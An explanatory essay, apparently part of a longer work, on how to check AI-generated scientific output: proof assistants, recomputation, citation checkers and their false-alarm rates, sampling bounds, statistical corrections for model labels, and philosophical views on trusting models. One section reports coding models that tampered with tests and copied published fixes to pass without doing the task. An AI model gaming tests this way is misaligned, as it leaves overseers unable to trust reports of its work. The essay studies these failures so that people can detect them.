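On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction.

None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel always catches a wrong sign, because the next line no longer follows. OpenAI had not presented the whole collection as verified. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, offers Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

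About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but Lean had not necessarily checked their main results. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. The code for the other roughly 250 theorems does state the main result, but as of mid-November nobody had systematically run the remaining tests on many of these.

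The three withdrawals are weak evidence that machine checking helps. All three stem from one mistake, and because 55% of the papers had no Lean code, that mistake would more likely than not have fallen among those papers even if checking made no difference. The way the kernel works is stronger evidence.

### Letting the model generate freely

The Riemann proof did not follow Mittelstadt and colleagues' rule, because Claude contributed mathematics that nobody had given it and there was no input to compare the result with. Yet the proof's conclusion is more secure than the most careful summary of a paper.

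The formula $e(1-d)$ for the share of items still wrong after a check explains why. A sound checker finds every invalid proof, so $d$ is 1 and the share is zero whatever the model's error rate $e$. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt in 100 and its attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one correct proof, and the kernel rejects the failures. There is therefore no need to restrict the model's task where a sound checker exists.

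Writing proofs for such a checker used to be too slow for most purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic used AI to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Proof assistants still can't check most scientific claims. Lean, for example, can confirm that a model of an epidemic implies a peak in March, but not that the model matches the real epidemic.

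### Recomputing a result

A more widely available check is to have a program recalculate a result from its inputs. If a draft reports 36 deaths among 150 patients as 26%, the program calculates 24% and flags the sentence. It can do this for every percentage, total and unit conversion in a manuscript, and it will catch every arithmetic error among them.

Checking the arithmetic does not show whether 36 was the right number. If a model swaps the deaths in the treated and untreated groups, the total is still correct. Rerunning the model's own code also would not reveal that the model mistook a standard error for a standard deviation. The person who writes the check has to choose the formula independently and start from the original data, not from the model's table.

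### Checking a program once

A scientist can avoid checking thousands of outputs by having the model write a program to convert the records rather than convert them itself. People test the program once, and it then treats every record the same way.

Suppose an author has to turn 6,000 PubMed identifiers into references, the task that went wrong for the two scientists who used Copilot. If a model writes the references directly, someone has to look up all 6,000 to check them, which takes 100 hours at a minute each. The model could instead write forty lines of code that use each identifier to fetch its record from PubMed and copy the authors, title, journal and year into the right places. The model then can't invent a title or name, because the code copies them directly from PubMed.

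Someone still has to read the code and test it, which might take an afternoon. The tests should cover difficult cases, such as a paper by an organisation, a paper with 300 authors, a title in French and an identifier that doesn't exist. If one record in 1,000 has an organisation as its author and the code drops the name, a random sample of 50 records would miss the problem 95% of the time. The code should also stop with an error when a field is empty or PubMed doesn't respond, and never use a model to fill the gap.

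Any mistake the checks miss will affect every record of the same kind, so it is easier to notice than a scattered error. One correction to the code fixes all the affected records.

The program cannot detect a wrong identifier. If the writer swaps two digits, PubMed may return a real paper on another subject, and the program will format that paper's citation as usual. If the writer also supplies the first author's surname for each paper, the program can compare it with the PubMed record, which would catch most of these errors.

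The same approach works for changing file layouts, converting units and renaming columns, but not for prose, because nobody can write down rules for a faithful paraphrase.

### Looking things up in a database

A program can search a database for each reference in a manuscript. Princeton CITP planted five kinds of citation error in excerpts from legal briefs. A lookup can expose two of them, a case that doesn't exist and a name that doesn't match its case number. The checker needs the text of the judgment to find the other three, which are a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a case that doesn't support the argument.

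A version of GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web found all of the non-existent cases and 84.0% of the misrepresented ones. It found only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, because free databases often omit the official pagination. How many errors a lookup finds therefore depends as much on what the database contains as on the program.

Matching a reference to a database record can be difficult because one paper may list an author as Kate and another as Katherine. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer that starts with fixed rules, such as ignoring capitals and recognising common abbreviations. If every field then matches a database record, it accepts the reference without using a language model to compare them. Language models examine only the unclear cases and can label them "potential" when the evidence is inconclusive.

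CiteTracer flagged 929 of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers as hallucinated and marked the other 28 as "potential". It wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 genuine references (3.3%) as hallucinated. When it read the references from PDFs, that rate rose to 6.8%.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A program test runs code on an input whose correct output someone already knows. Suppose the task is to write code that finds the median, the middle value of a list, and the test checks that the list 1, 2, 3 gives 2. Code that calculates the average would also pass, as would code that always prints 2.

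Microsoft AI's coding models looked up published fixes and tampered with tests, so this is a practical problem, and it grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, and 1% of its wrong attempts pass the tests. About half of the programs that pass will then be wrong. If the model solves the task in only 0.1% of attempts, ten out of eleven programs that pass are wrong. Generating many candidates and keeping those that pass is safe with a sound checker, but with weak tests it mostly selects wrong programs.

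Developers can make this harder by hiding some tests from the model. For a scientific calculation, it often helps to write a slow but simple version by hand and compare its results with those of the model's code on thousands of random inputs. If one version computed the average and the other the median, their results would differ almost immediately.

### False alarms from reference checkers

A model judge can check things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a paragraph follows from its source, but it also makes errors. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a reference checker that combines web searches, Google Scholar and a model judge on 3,356 references from real manuscripts and databases. The system caught all 467 bad references and wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889 genuine ones. They report an accuracy of 97.2%, but these published counts give 97.0%.

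Commercial systems did much worse on the same references. GPT-5.2 and the detector GPTZero each flagged nearly half of the genuine ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 14%. All four also missed more than a fifth of the bad references. Shi and colleagues found that the general-purpose models did not reliably search for a reference even when told to.

On a second set, whose bad references were deliberately altered copies of real ones, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 genuine references and Claude flagged 94%. A false alarm rate measured on one collection therefore does little to predict the rate on another. Newer models may be better. In Li and colleagues' test of CiteTracer, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 6% of genuine references as hallucinated and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 2%.

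Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when errors are rare. If a share $e$ of references is fabricated, and the checker has a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,f}$$

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 27 in every 10,000 references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025. The table shows what would happen if a checker found all 27.

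| False alarm rate | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 73% |
| 1% | 100 | 21% |
| 3.5% (CiteAudit) | about 350 | 7% |
| 48% (GPT-5.2) | about 4,800 | 0.6% |

When only 0.3% of references are bad, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will be wrong in nearly four of every five flags. In CiteAudit's own test, 82% of its flags were correct, a better result because 14% of the references there were bad. Accuracy is also a poor measure when errors are this rare, since a program that approved every reference would be 99.7% accurate.

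Such a checker is still useful for choosing which references a person should look up. With the 1% checker, a person has to examine 127 references instead of 10,000, which takes about two hours instead of 167. But it is dangerous for an editor to treat a flag as proof that a reference is fake, because a paper with 30 genuine references has a 26% chance of getting at least one false flag. Li and colleagues advise verifying flagged citations by hand before making any editorial decision.

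### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

A model judge is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself. If a model changes the 35 °C in the chemist's notebook to 135 °C, a judge that has also learned 135 °C as the melting point may miss the change, because it would have predicted the same value.

Shared habits probably also help explain why the models in *Sci2Pol* often approved overstated claims. Automatic test results can therefore improve while this kind of error stays just as common.

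Suppose a writer model and a judge model each get 2% of items wrong, and an error gets through only when both are wrong about the same item. If their errors are independent, errors get through on four items in 10,000. If half of each model's errors are on the same items, because of a badly scanned page or a false belief common in the training text, they get through on at least 100. Using a judge from a different developer may help, but probably less than one would hope, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

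Changing the question may help more than adding another judge. A program can give the judge only the notebook and ask what temperature it records, instead of showing it the sentence and asking whether the sentence is faithful. Ordinary code then compares the answer with the output. The judge doesn't see the wrong value, so it can't just agree with it. If the judge misreads the notebook as 135 °C, the error will still pass, and only someone who looks at the page will find it.

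## What can be concluded when only a sample is checked?

In large studies, a model often labels or extracts everything and people check a random sample. At 30 seconds per value, checking a table of 10,000 values takes about 83 hours, while checking 300 of them takes two and a half. The sample shows roughly how often the model errs. Researchers can also use it to correct an average or a comparison calculated from the model's labels, although most of the individual errors stay in the data.

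### No errors in 300

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen values and find no errors. If 1% of all the values were wrong, a random 300 would be free of errors with probability

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

If a researcher checks a random sample of 300 values and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, finding no errors in $n$ items gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. A table of 10,000 values could still contain 100 errors at the 1% limit, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without an error. If the 300 values contain three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 1% and the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

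The calculation works only if every value had the same chance of selection. The first 300 rows of a table, for example, may all come from recent papers with tidy layouts. The limit also applies only to the model, prompt and kind of input in the sample, so a laboratory needs a new sample when the developer updates the model, when someone changes the prompt, or when the next batch of papers dates from the 1980s. If someone finds two errors, rewrites the prompt and tests it on the same 300 values, a clean result may only mean that the new prompt suits those values.

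A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 values come from scanned papers, and the model gets 30% of those wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is 0.6%, which is below the 1% limit, and a random sample of 300 has a 16% chance of containing no errors. But anyone who uses only the values from scanned papers will have data that are 30% wrong. Checking an extra 100 values from the scans would reveal this.

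Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 70% of them, finding none in 300 values gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.4% instead of 1%. The sample gives no limit for errors that reviewers never notice.

### How a few errors can create a finding

A study's conclusion can be wrong even when the model's error rate is low. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether abstracts of company-funded trials mention serious side effects less often than abstracts of publicly funded trials. There are 5,000 abstracts of each kind, and 20% of each kind mention a serious side effect. The model labels the publicly funded abstracts perfectly but misses a fifth of the mentions in the company-funded ones, because their wording is milder.

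The model made 200 errors in 10,000 abstracts, so its labels are 98% accurate. But the labels mark side effects in 16% of company-funded abstracts and 20% of the others. If the two groups had the same rate, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a million studies. The researcher would report a strong finding that comes entirely from the model's mistakes, and labeling more abstracts with the same model would make it look more certain.

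If the model had spread the same 200 errors evenly, both groups would show 18% and there would be no false difference. The false difference arises when errors are correlated with the variable under study, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure that correlation. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate but had errors correlated in this way. The regression's 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 40% of the time.

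### "LLM hacking"

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had human labels, and had 18 models label the same texts with several prompts each. They then ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the model's labels for each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted the model's result as wrong if it disagreed with the human-label result about whether there was a significant difference or about its direction.

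The rate of wrong conclusions, averaged over two situations, ranged from about 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Random labels would have led to wrong conclusions about 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance.

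More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but high accuracy did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task on essays, some labels scored 93% on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false labels, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The wording of the prompt made little difference on average.

Someone willing to choose among the results could find a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that showed none in the human labels, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model or prompt "LLM hacking", even if it is accidental. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Baumann and colleagues recommend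 registering the model and prompt before starting and reporting every combination tried.

The 31% may overstate how often the models' labels led to false conclusions about the world. If a test gives a p-value of 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with the model's, that counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence is practically the same. Some differences that appeared only with the models' labels may also have been real. But the team found high error rates even for results far from the 0.05 threshold. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer within 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, so newer models may do considerably better.

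### Prediction-powered inference

The checked sample can do more than measure accuracy. It also shows how far the model's errors push the result and in which direction, so a researcher can subtract that effect. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this into a general method. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

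The first term is the average of the model's labels $f$ on $N$ items that nobody has checked. The second comes from the gold-standard sample, the $n$ items that people have also labelled, and is the average of the true label $Y$ minus the model's label. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's labels and $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of its errors.

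Suppose a model labels 10,000 press releases and marks 30% of them as exaggerated. People label another 500, chosen at random from the same source. The model marks 30% of these as exaggerated too, but people mark 25%. The model has wrongly flagged 7.5% of the 500 and missed exaggeration in another 2.5%, so it is 90% accurate on this sample. The correction is 25 − 30 = −5 points, which lowers the estimate for the 10,000 from 30% to 25%.

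| Labels used | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1–30.9% |
| People's labels only | 25% | 1.9 points | 21.2–28.8% |
| Both, with the correction | 25% | 1.5 points | 22.1–27.9% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't include 25%. The corrected interval includes 25% and is narrower than the interval from people's labels alone. People would have to label about 870 press releases instead of 500 to get the same precision without the model.

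A better model would save more work. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 0.5%, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, and people working alone would need to label more than 4,800 press releases to match it. If the model labelled at random, the standard error would rise to 3 points, higher than if the model were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the model's labels by a number $\lambda$, which it chooses from the data. When $\lambda$ is zero, the method uses only the people's labels.

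The same correction removes the false finding about company-funded trials. If people check 250 abstracts from each group, they will find about ten missed side effects among the company-funded ones and none among the others. Correcting each group separately brings both estimates back to about 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions of the correction for medians and regression coefficients.

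The method makes no assumption about how the model errs, but it needs the checked items to come from the same population as the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that the model's labels must also be independent of the data in the analysis. A researcher who adjusts the prompt until it does well on the 500 checked press releases breaks this rule. The model will then make fewer errors on those 500 than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. The researcher can avoid this problem by setting aside another 100 press releases for adjusting the prompt.

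### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher may want to check some items more often than others, for example half of the scanned papers but only 1% of the rest. The method that Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, design-based supervised learning, allows for this by giving every item a corrected label:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a separate statistical model's prediction of the human label, based on the language model's label and other facts about the item. $R_i$ is 1 if people checked the item and 0 if they did not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability, set by the researcher, that the item is checked. An unchecked item keeps its prediction.

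A checked item can get a corrected label that makes no sense for a single text. If it had a 5% chance of selection, the prediction was 1 and people said 0, its corrected label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. The average is still right because the checked item represents 20 similar ones, most of which nobody checked. The researcher then runs the planned regression on these corrected labels. If every item has the same chance of selection and $\hat g$ is the language model's own label, the average is essentially the prediction-powered estimate.

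The researcher has to know each item's chance of being selected for checking, and no item's chance can be zero. The whole collection therefore has to be available at the start, so the method can't cover texts that arrive after the checking is done. The human labels also have to be right. The correction fixes the average and not the individual items, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular paper reports a side effect.

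Egami and colleagues tested the correction on 18 datasets. In one, a language model sorted 500 texts into misinformation and other material with 78% accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals from its labels alone contained the true share of misinformation 0.6% of the time. After correction with 100 human labels, the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the 100 human labels alone, so adding the language model's labels reduced the error modestly.

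### Later tests of the corrections

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They used four datasets and four sources of automatic labels, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured how close each method came to the regression results that expert labels for every text would give. On average, both methods were more accurate than a small set of expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning was usually the more accurate of the two. But on a dataset about misinformation, it did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and the team could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Estimating several regression coefficients probably takes more expert labels than estimating a single share, for which 100 were enough in the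 earlier test.

Baumann and colleagues report less encouraging results. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false findings, but corrections of this kind also increased the share of real effects missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without a correction. This is partly because corrected intervals include the uncertainty in the model's labels. The uncorrected analysis treats those labels as certain, so it detects more effects, many of them false. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to a lower rate of wrong conclusions than any method that involved a model, though the rate was still about 20%.

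These two studies don't necessarily conflict, since one measured the distance from the right answer and the other counted verdicts of "significant" or "not significant". It seems sensible for a researcher with a few hundred human labels to calculate the result both from those labels alone and with the correction. If the interval is barely narrower with the correction, the model has added little information.

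### When the human labels are wrong or missing

Both corrections pull the estimate towards whatever the checkers say. If the checkers call 25% of the press releases exaggerated and a careful expert would say 28%, the corrected estimate will settle at 25% no matter how many items the model labels.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice to deal with this. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the label for a random part of that sample. The expert's labels correct the coders', and the corrected labels then correct the model's. In one of their simulations, coders labelled about 5,000 of 50,000 items and an expert reviewed about a quarter of those. Across their experiments, the intervals contained the right value as often as they should, and the error was 10–17% lower than with the expert's labels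 alone, as long as the coders' labels were somewhat informative. "Right" here means the label the expert procedure would give, which may be the only standard available for something like exaggeration.

Some researchers have no trustworthy labels at all. For them, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes using three or more models and estimating each one's error rates from how they agree and disagree. The method assumes that one model's error doesn't make another's more likely among texts with the same true label and the same measured features, such as length and difficulty. Some texts can be hard for every model, as long as the measured features capture what makes them hard.

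That assumption is strong, because models tend to share mistakes, and three models that make the same mistake will look accurate. Egami and Shin propose statistical tests that can detect some shared errors when there are more than three models, and they report good results in a trial where the assumption held only approximately. Even so, a few hundred careful human labels seem a safer basis than a fourth model.

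### Dropping the doubtful claims

Even a correct average over thousands of texts doesn't show a researcher whether a particular paragraph is reliable. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use a checked sample to decide which claims to delete from an answer. Their method splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many contain the same claim. It then removes every claim that scores below a cut-off.

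The cut-off comes from questions whose answers people have already checked claim by claim. For each one, a program finds the lowest cut-off that would leave only true claims. Suppose there are 50 questions and the researcher wants at least 80% of answers to be entirely true. The program sorts the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 41st. The cut-off needed for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places in that order, so the 41st cut-off has a 41/51 chance of being high enough, or just over 80%.

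The team tested this on short biographies by GPT-4, of which only 25–30% were entirely true. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, the filter removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. In other kinds of text, deleting a claim can leave later claims unsupported. If the filter removes the third step of a derivation, for example, the fourth no longer follows. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining text stays coherent.

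The 80% is an average over questions, so the guarantee would still hold if answers about famous people were entirely true 95% of the time and answers about obscure people 60% of the time. The guarantee depends on the new questions and answers being of the same kind as the checked ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the checked answers differ from the new ones. Their models had the relevant reference text in the prompt, which is closer to the use that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. When the team set the cut-off using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by a small open model, the share of entirely true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the checked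 questions raised the share again, but it also made the cut-off stricter, which left many answers with no claims.

An empty answer counts as entirely true, so a high score may mean only that the filter deleted nearly everything. Researchers need to know how many answers still contain useful information, as well as how many are true. A laboratory that switches to a new model has to check a fresh set of that model's answers by hand before it can rely on the old target.

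## Is relying on checked output the same as trusting the model?

A scientist who checks 300 of the 10,000 values a model extracted and then uses the whole table relies on the model for the other 9,700. In everyday speech, this counts as trusting the model. Philosophers usually reserve "trust" for something more demanding, and the difference affects who is responsible for an error.

### Trust and reliance

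In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. After someone poisons food in a local shop, customers may stop trusting each other but still buy food there, relying on the new security guards to deter poisoners.

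Baier also treats trust as leaving a particular thing in someone's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple, even with good intentions, breaks the parents' trust by taking on more than they entrusted to her. A model that changes the chemist's 35 °C to 135 °C also goes beyond its task. The parents can complain to someone who can understand and owe them an apology, but the chemist can only change the prompt or check more closely. On Baier's account, the chemist therefore relies on the model without trusting it, much as the neighbours relied on Kant's walks.

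Checking a model is simpler than checking a person. According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier thought that trust between people can go wrong if they check on each other constantly, or if they avoid all checks for fear of giving offence. A laboratory doesn't have to strike this balance with a model and can check its output as often as resources allow.

Scientists often can't check one another's work. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved short-lived particles called charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many co-authors on such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

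Hardwig argues that a reader who hasn't seen the evidence for a result can still rationally believe it, given good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. Those reasons add nothing to the evidence, so the chain of trust has to end with a person who did the work. If a model invents a reference, the chain doesn't lead to any such person. When a model rewrites a paper's findings, the chain runs through the model to the researchers, and the reader needs some reason to think that the model hasn't changed the findings.

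### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true. Some philosophers think the word fits language models. They argue that a model either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or has something like intentions, which come from training it to produce convincing text. In both cases, it produces true and false sentences in the same way.

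If they are right, a model's statements are not testimony. When a colleague tells a chemist that a sample melted at 135 °C, the chemist can believe it partly because the colleague would not have said so without looking at the thermometer, and a model's statements don't come with that assurance.

Wachter and colleagues reply that this description fits less well once developers have also trained a model towards truth, for example by penalising confident errors. Something can also be accurate without having intentions. A thermometer has none, and people believe its readings because they change with the temperature.

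A scientist can test a model in a similar way. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI "lie" without referring to intentions. Under its more precise definition, a falsehood is a lie if, across many slightly different situations, the system's statements would vary with what benefits the system and hardly at all with the facts. For a transformation task, someone could change the notebook's 35 °C to 38 °C and see whether the model's sentence changes too. If it gives 135 °C both times, the number came from training, not the notebook. Repeating this with a few hundred altered notes would show how closely the output follows the source. The output still wouldn't be testimony, but someone who only needs an accurate copy doesn't need testimony.

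### A record of reliable performance

Scientists already believe the results of computer simulations with far more steps than anyone could inspect. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that this belief is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso makes it likely that the next cup will be good too if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

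Goldman's general theory requires only that the process is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer knows it. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes a similar demand where errors could have serious moral or legal consequences. Durán has since extended the approach from simulations to a wider range of algorithms. Language models can be judged by the same four sources of reliability, but they do less well on them:

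| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Compare the program with the equations it should solve, and its results with measurements | There are no equations for a faithful paraphrase, but people can compare outputs with a ground truth |
| Robustness analysis | See whether differently built models give the same result | Models may agree because they learned from much the same text |
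| History of success and failure | Look at how earlier uses turned out | The record may not apply after the next update |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists to judge the simulation | Reviewers miss many errors |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source, and verification and validation stronger. A scientist who reads a model's output and finds it plausible is therefore using the weakest of their four sources. Comparing a random sample of the output with the original papers is a form of validation and gives much better grounds for believing it.

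The record also has to cover the right process. In Romanov and colleagues' test, Opus 4.7 had a better average than Kimi K2.6 but failed on a scanned paper that Kimi read well. That process could be correctly described as "Opus extracting data" or "Opus extracting data from a bad scan", and the two have very different records. The narrower description is more useful, but fewer past cases fit it. A laboratory with 10,000 checked values may have only 20 from old scans, and even if all 20 are correct, the error rate for scans could still be as high as about 14%.

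A good record may also not be enough when an error would do serious harm. A model that copies 99.99% of drug doses correctly is reliable by most standards, but the one error in 10,000 could be a tenfold overdose. A pharmacist can be justified in believing a dose is correct and still have good reason to look it up before anyone takes the drug.

### Judging the statement

Evans and colleagues avoid the question of what a model believes or intends by setting a standard for its statements. They separate truthfulness from honesty:

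$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}$$

$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

A checker can test a model's truthfulness by comparing its statements with the world, but testing its honesty would require finding out what the model believes, if it believes anything. A rule that required only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded for a false statement could comply by coming to believe that statement.

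No system gets everything right, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. This standard rises as models improve. Leading models now rarely invent references, so inventing half of them would be less excusable in a new system than it was in GPT-3.5 in 2023.

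Truthfulness can conflict with faithfulness to a source. A current model could recognise that the chemist's 35 °C is probably false, but writing 135 °C instead would be unfaithful to the notebook. Evans and colleagues generally would not penalise a falsehood caused by a misleading source, though that excuse is weaker when the system could have recognised the error. "The notebook gives a melting point of 35 °C" is both true and faithful, and it lets the chemist see the odd reading. A prompt could ask for this wording whenever a value looks wrong.

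Someone also has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over the bodies that judge AI statements, or that a fixed idea of the truth could discourage new ways of finding it. The second danger seems greater in science, because a correct result that overturns accepted opinion may at first look false. Evans and colleagues would let systems propose unconventional views and use the rules mainly against egregious untruths.

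That restraint is sensible, but it limits the standard's usefulness in scientific writing, where a misleading change may be as small as replacing "reduced" with "reduces". The standard also almost never requires a system to volunteer information, so a summary that leaves out a drug's side effects could pass, even though it might mislead a doctor more than a wrong date would.

### What checking leaves to the model

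If people check every output, it may seem that they don't need to rely on the model at all. That is true with a perfect check, as when a proof assistant accepts a proof. Human reviewers miss errors, so the model's accuracy still matters. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of items wrong, and a reviewer finds a share $d$ of the errors and never rejects a correct item. The probability that an accepted item is right is

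$$\frac{1-e}{1-e\,d}$$

With a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, an accepted value is 99.4% likely to be right if the model gets 2% of values wrong, but only 93% likely if it gets 20% wrong. So someone who believes the accepted value is relying on both the reviewer and the model. If nobody checks the value, $d$ is 0 and the probability is the model's accuracy, $1-e$.

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of the 10,000 values in a table against the source papers, and a colleague knows that the sample was random. Neither has direct evidence for any of the other 9,700 values. Whether they are justified in believing those values depends on the whole procedure, including how they drew the sample, how well the reviewer read the papers, and whether the unchecked values resemble the checked ones.

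Hardwig discusses a similar case, in which several scientists each know part of an argument and take the rest on one another's word. He thinks we must say either that a person can know the conclusion without having the evidence, or that the group knows it although no single member does. The second description fits the checked table fairly well. But in a physics collaboration, someone worked out each number and can explain how. No person worked out value 7,214, though anyone with the paper can check it in half a minute if the table gives the page number. Without page numbers, readers have little more than the overall error rate to go on.

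### The proposed legal duty

Wachter and colleagues want developers to be legally responsible for reducing what they call "careless speech". This is text that answers a factual prompt, appears authoritative and has at least one of several faults, such as a factual error, one-sided sources, missing context, no sign of uncertainty or a reference unrelated to the claim. A summary of a trial that enrolled only men over sixty could count if it omits that restriction, even if every sentence in it is true. Wachter and colleagues don't think a model can care about anything, so they attribute the carelessness to developers' design decisions.

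They worry most about harm that builds up. A slightly wrong account of a finding may do little damage at first, but people repeat it, and developers then train new models on the repetitions. Majority views may also crowd out minority ones, because models are biased towards what appears most often in their training text.

In 2024 Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most applied only to particular sectors, professions or public institutions. The EU's AI Act required that users be told when they were talking to a chatbot, which gives no information about whether its answers are correct. The most promising precedent they found was a German Federal Court of Justice ruling that Google was liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. According to the University of Oxford (2024), the proposed duty to tell the truth would require developers to disclose their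 training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build in fact checking and confidence scores.

Scientists could use reliable confidence scores to choose which values to check first. But the duty would be hard to enforce because, as Wachter and colleagues accept, people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular output is careless speech. They also want open, democratic processes to guide how developers align models with the truth. That makes sense for deciding whether an account of a debate represents both sides fairly, but not for determining a physical value such as the melting point of aspirin.

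### Who answers for an error in a paper?

Wachter and colleagues point out that a model's users and providers can be held accountable, though the model itself cannot. Under the PNAS and arXiv rules described earlier, authors are responsible for their published research, so they cannot excuse an error by saying that the chatbot made it up. A legal duty on developers might reduce errors, but authors would still have to answer for those they publish.

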